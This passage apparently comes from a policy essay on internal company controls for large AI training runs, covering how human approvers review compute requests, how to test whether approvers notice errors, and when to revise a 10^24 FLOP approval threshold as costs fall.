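The company can also make each decision more specific by showing the approver the ceiling, the estimate, the compute used so far and the reason the job failed the automatic checks, then asking for a maximum in FLOP. An approver who sees only a job name and an "approve" button has little to think about. The company could occasionally submit a test request with an obvious error, such as a model ten times larger than its stated purpose requires, and see whether anyone objects. If approvers keep missing these errors, the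 company should reduce the number of reviews or assign more people.

#### The threshold will become outdated

New chips only require a new peak rate in the first stage of the rule, but falling prices will gradually bring more jobs to the threshold. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine learning GPUs doubles every 2.1 years. Reaching 10^24 FLOP with a BF16 job at 40% utilization now costs about $1.26 million. At that rate, it would cost about $630,000 two years later, so more teams could afford it.

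There is a case for lowering a fixed threshold as training methods improve, because one employee can then produce a more capable model without exceeding it. But a company might be tempted to raise the threshold if its review queue is growing.

Erben and colleagues describe two ways to keep a threshold current. One is to set it at a fixed fraction of the compute used in the largest known training runs, such as a tenth. The other is to review it regularly, and they suggest twice a year. The first method is a poor fit for a rule about what one person may do alone, because the largest runs have grown about fourfold a year. The amount of compute a person could use without approval would grow just as fast, even if the company had become no better at noticing misuse.

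The company could regularly review whether to change the threshold by looking at how many jobs went to approvers, how many of those would have stayed below the threshold, and how capable a model its staff can now train with 10^24 FLOP. If poor estimates send too many jobs to approvers, the company should improve the estimates and narrow the margin before it raises the threshold.
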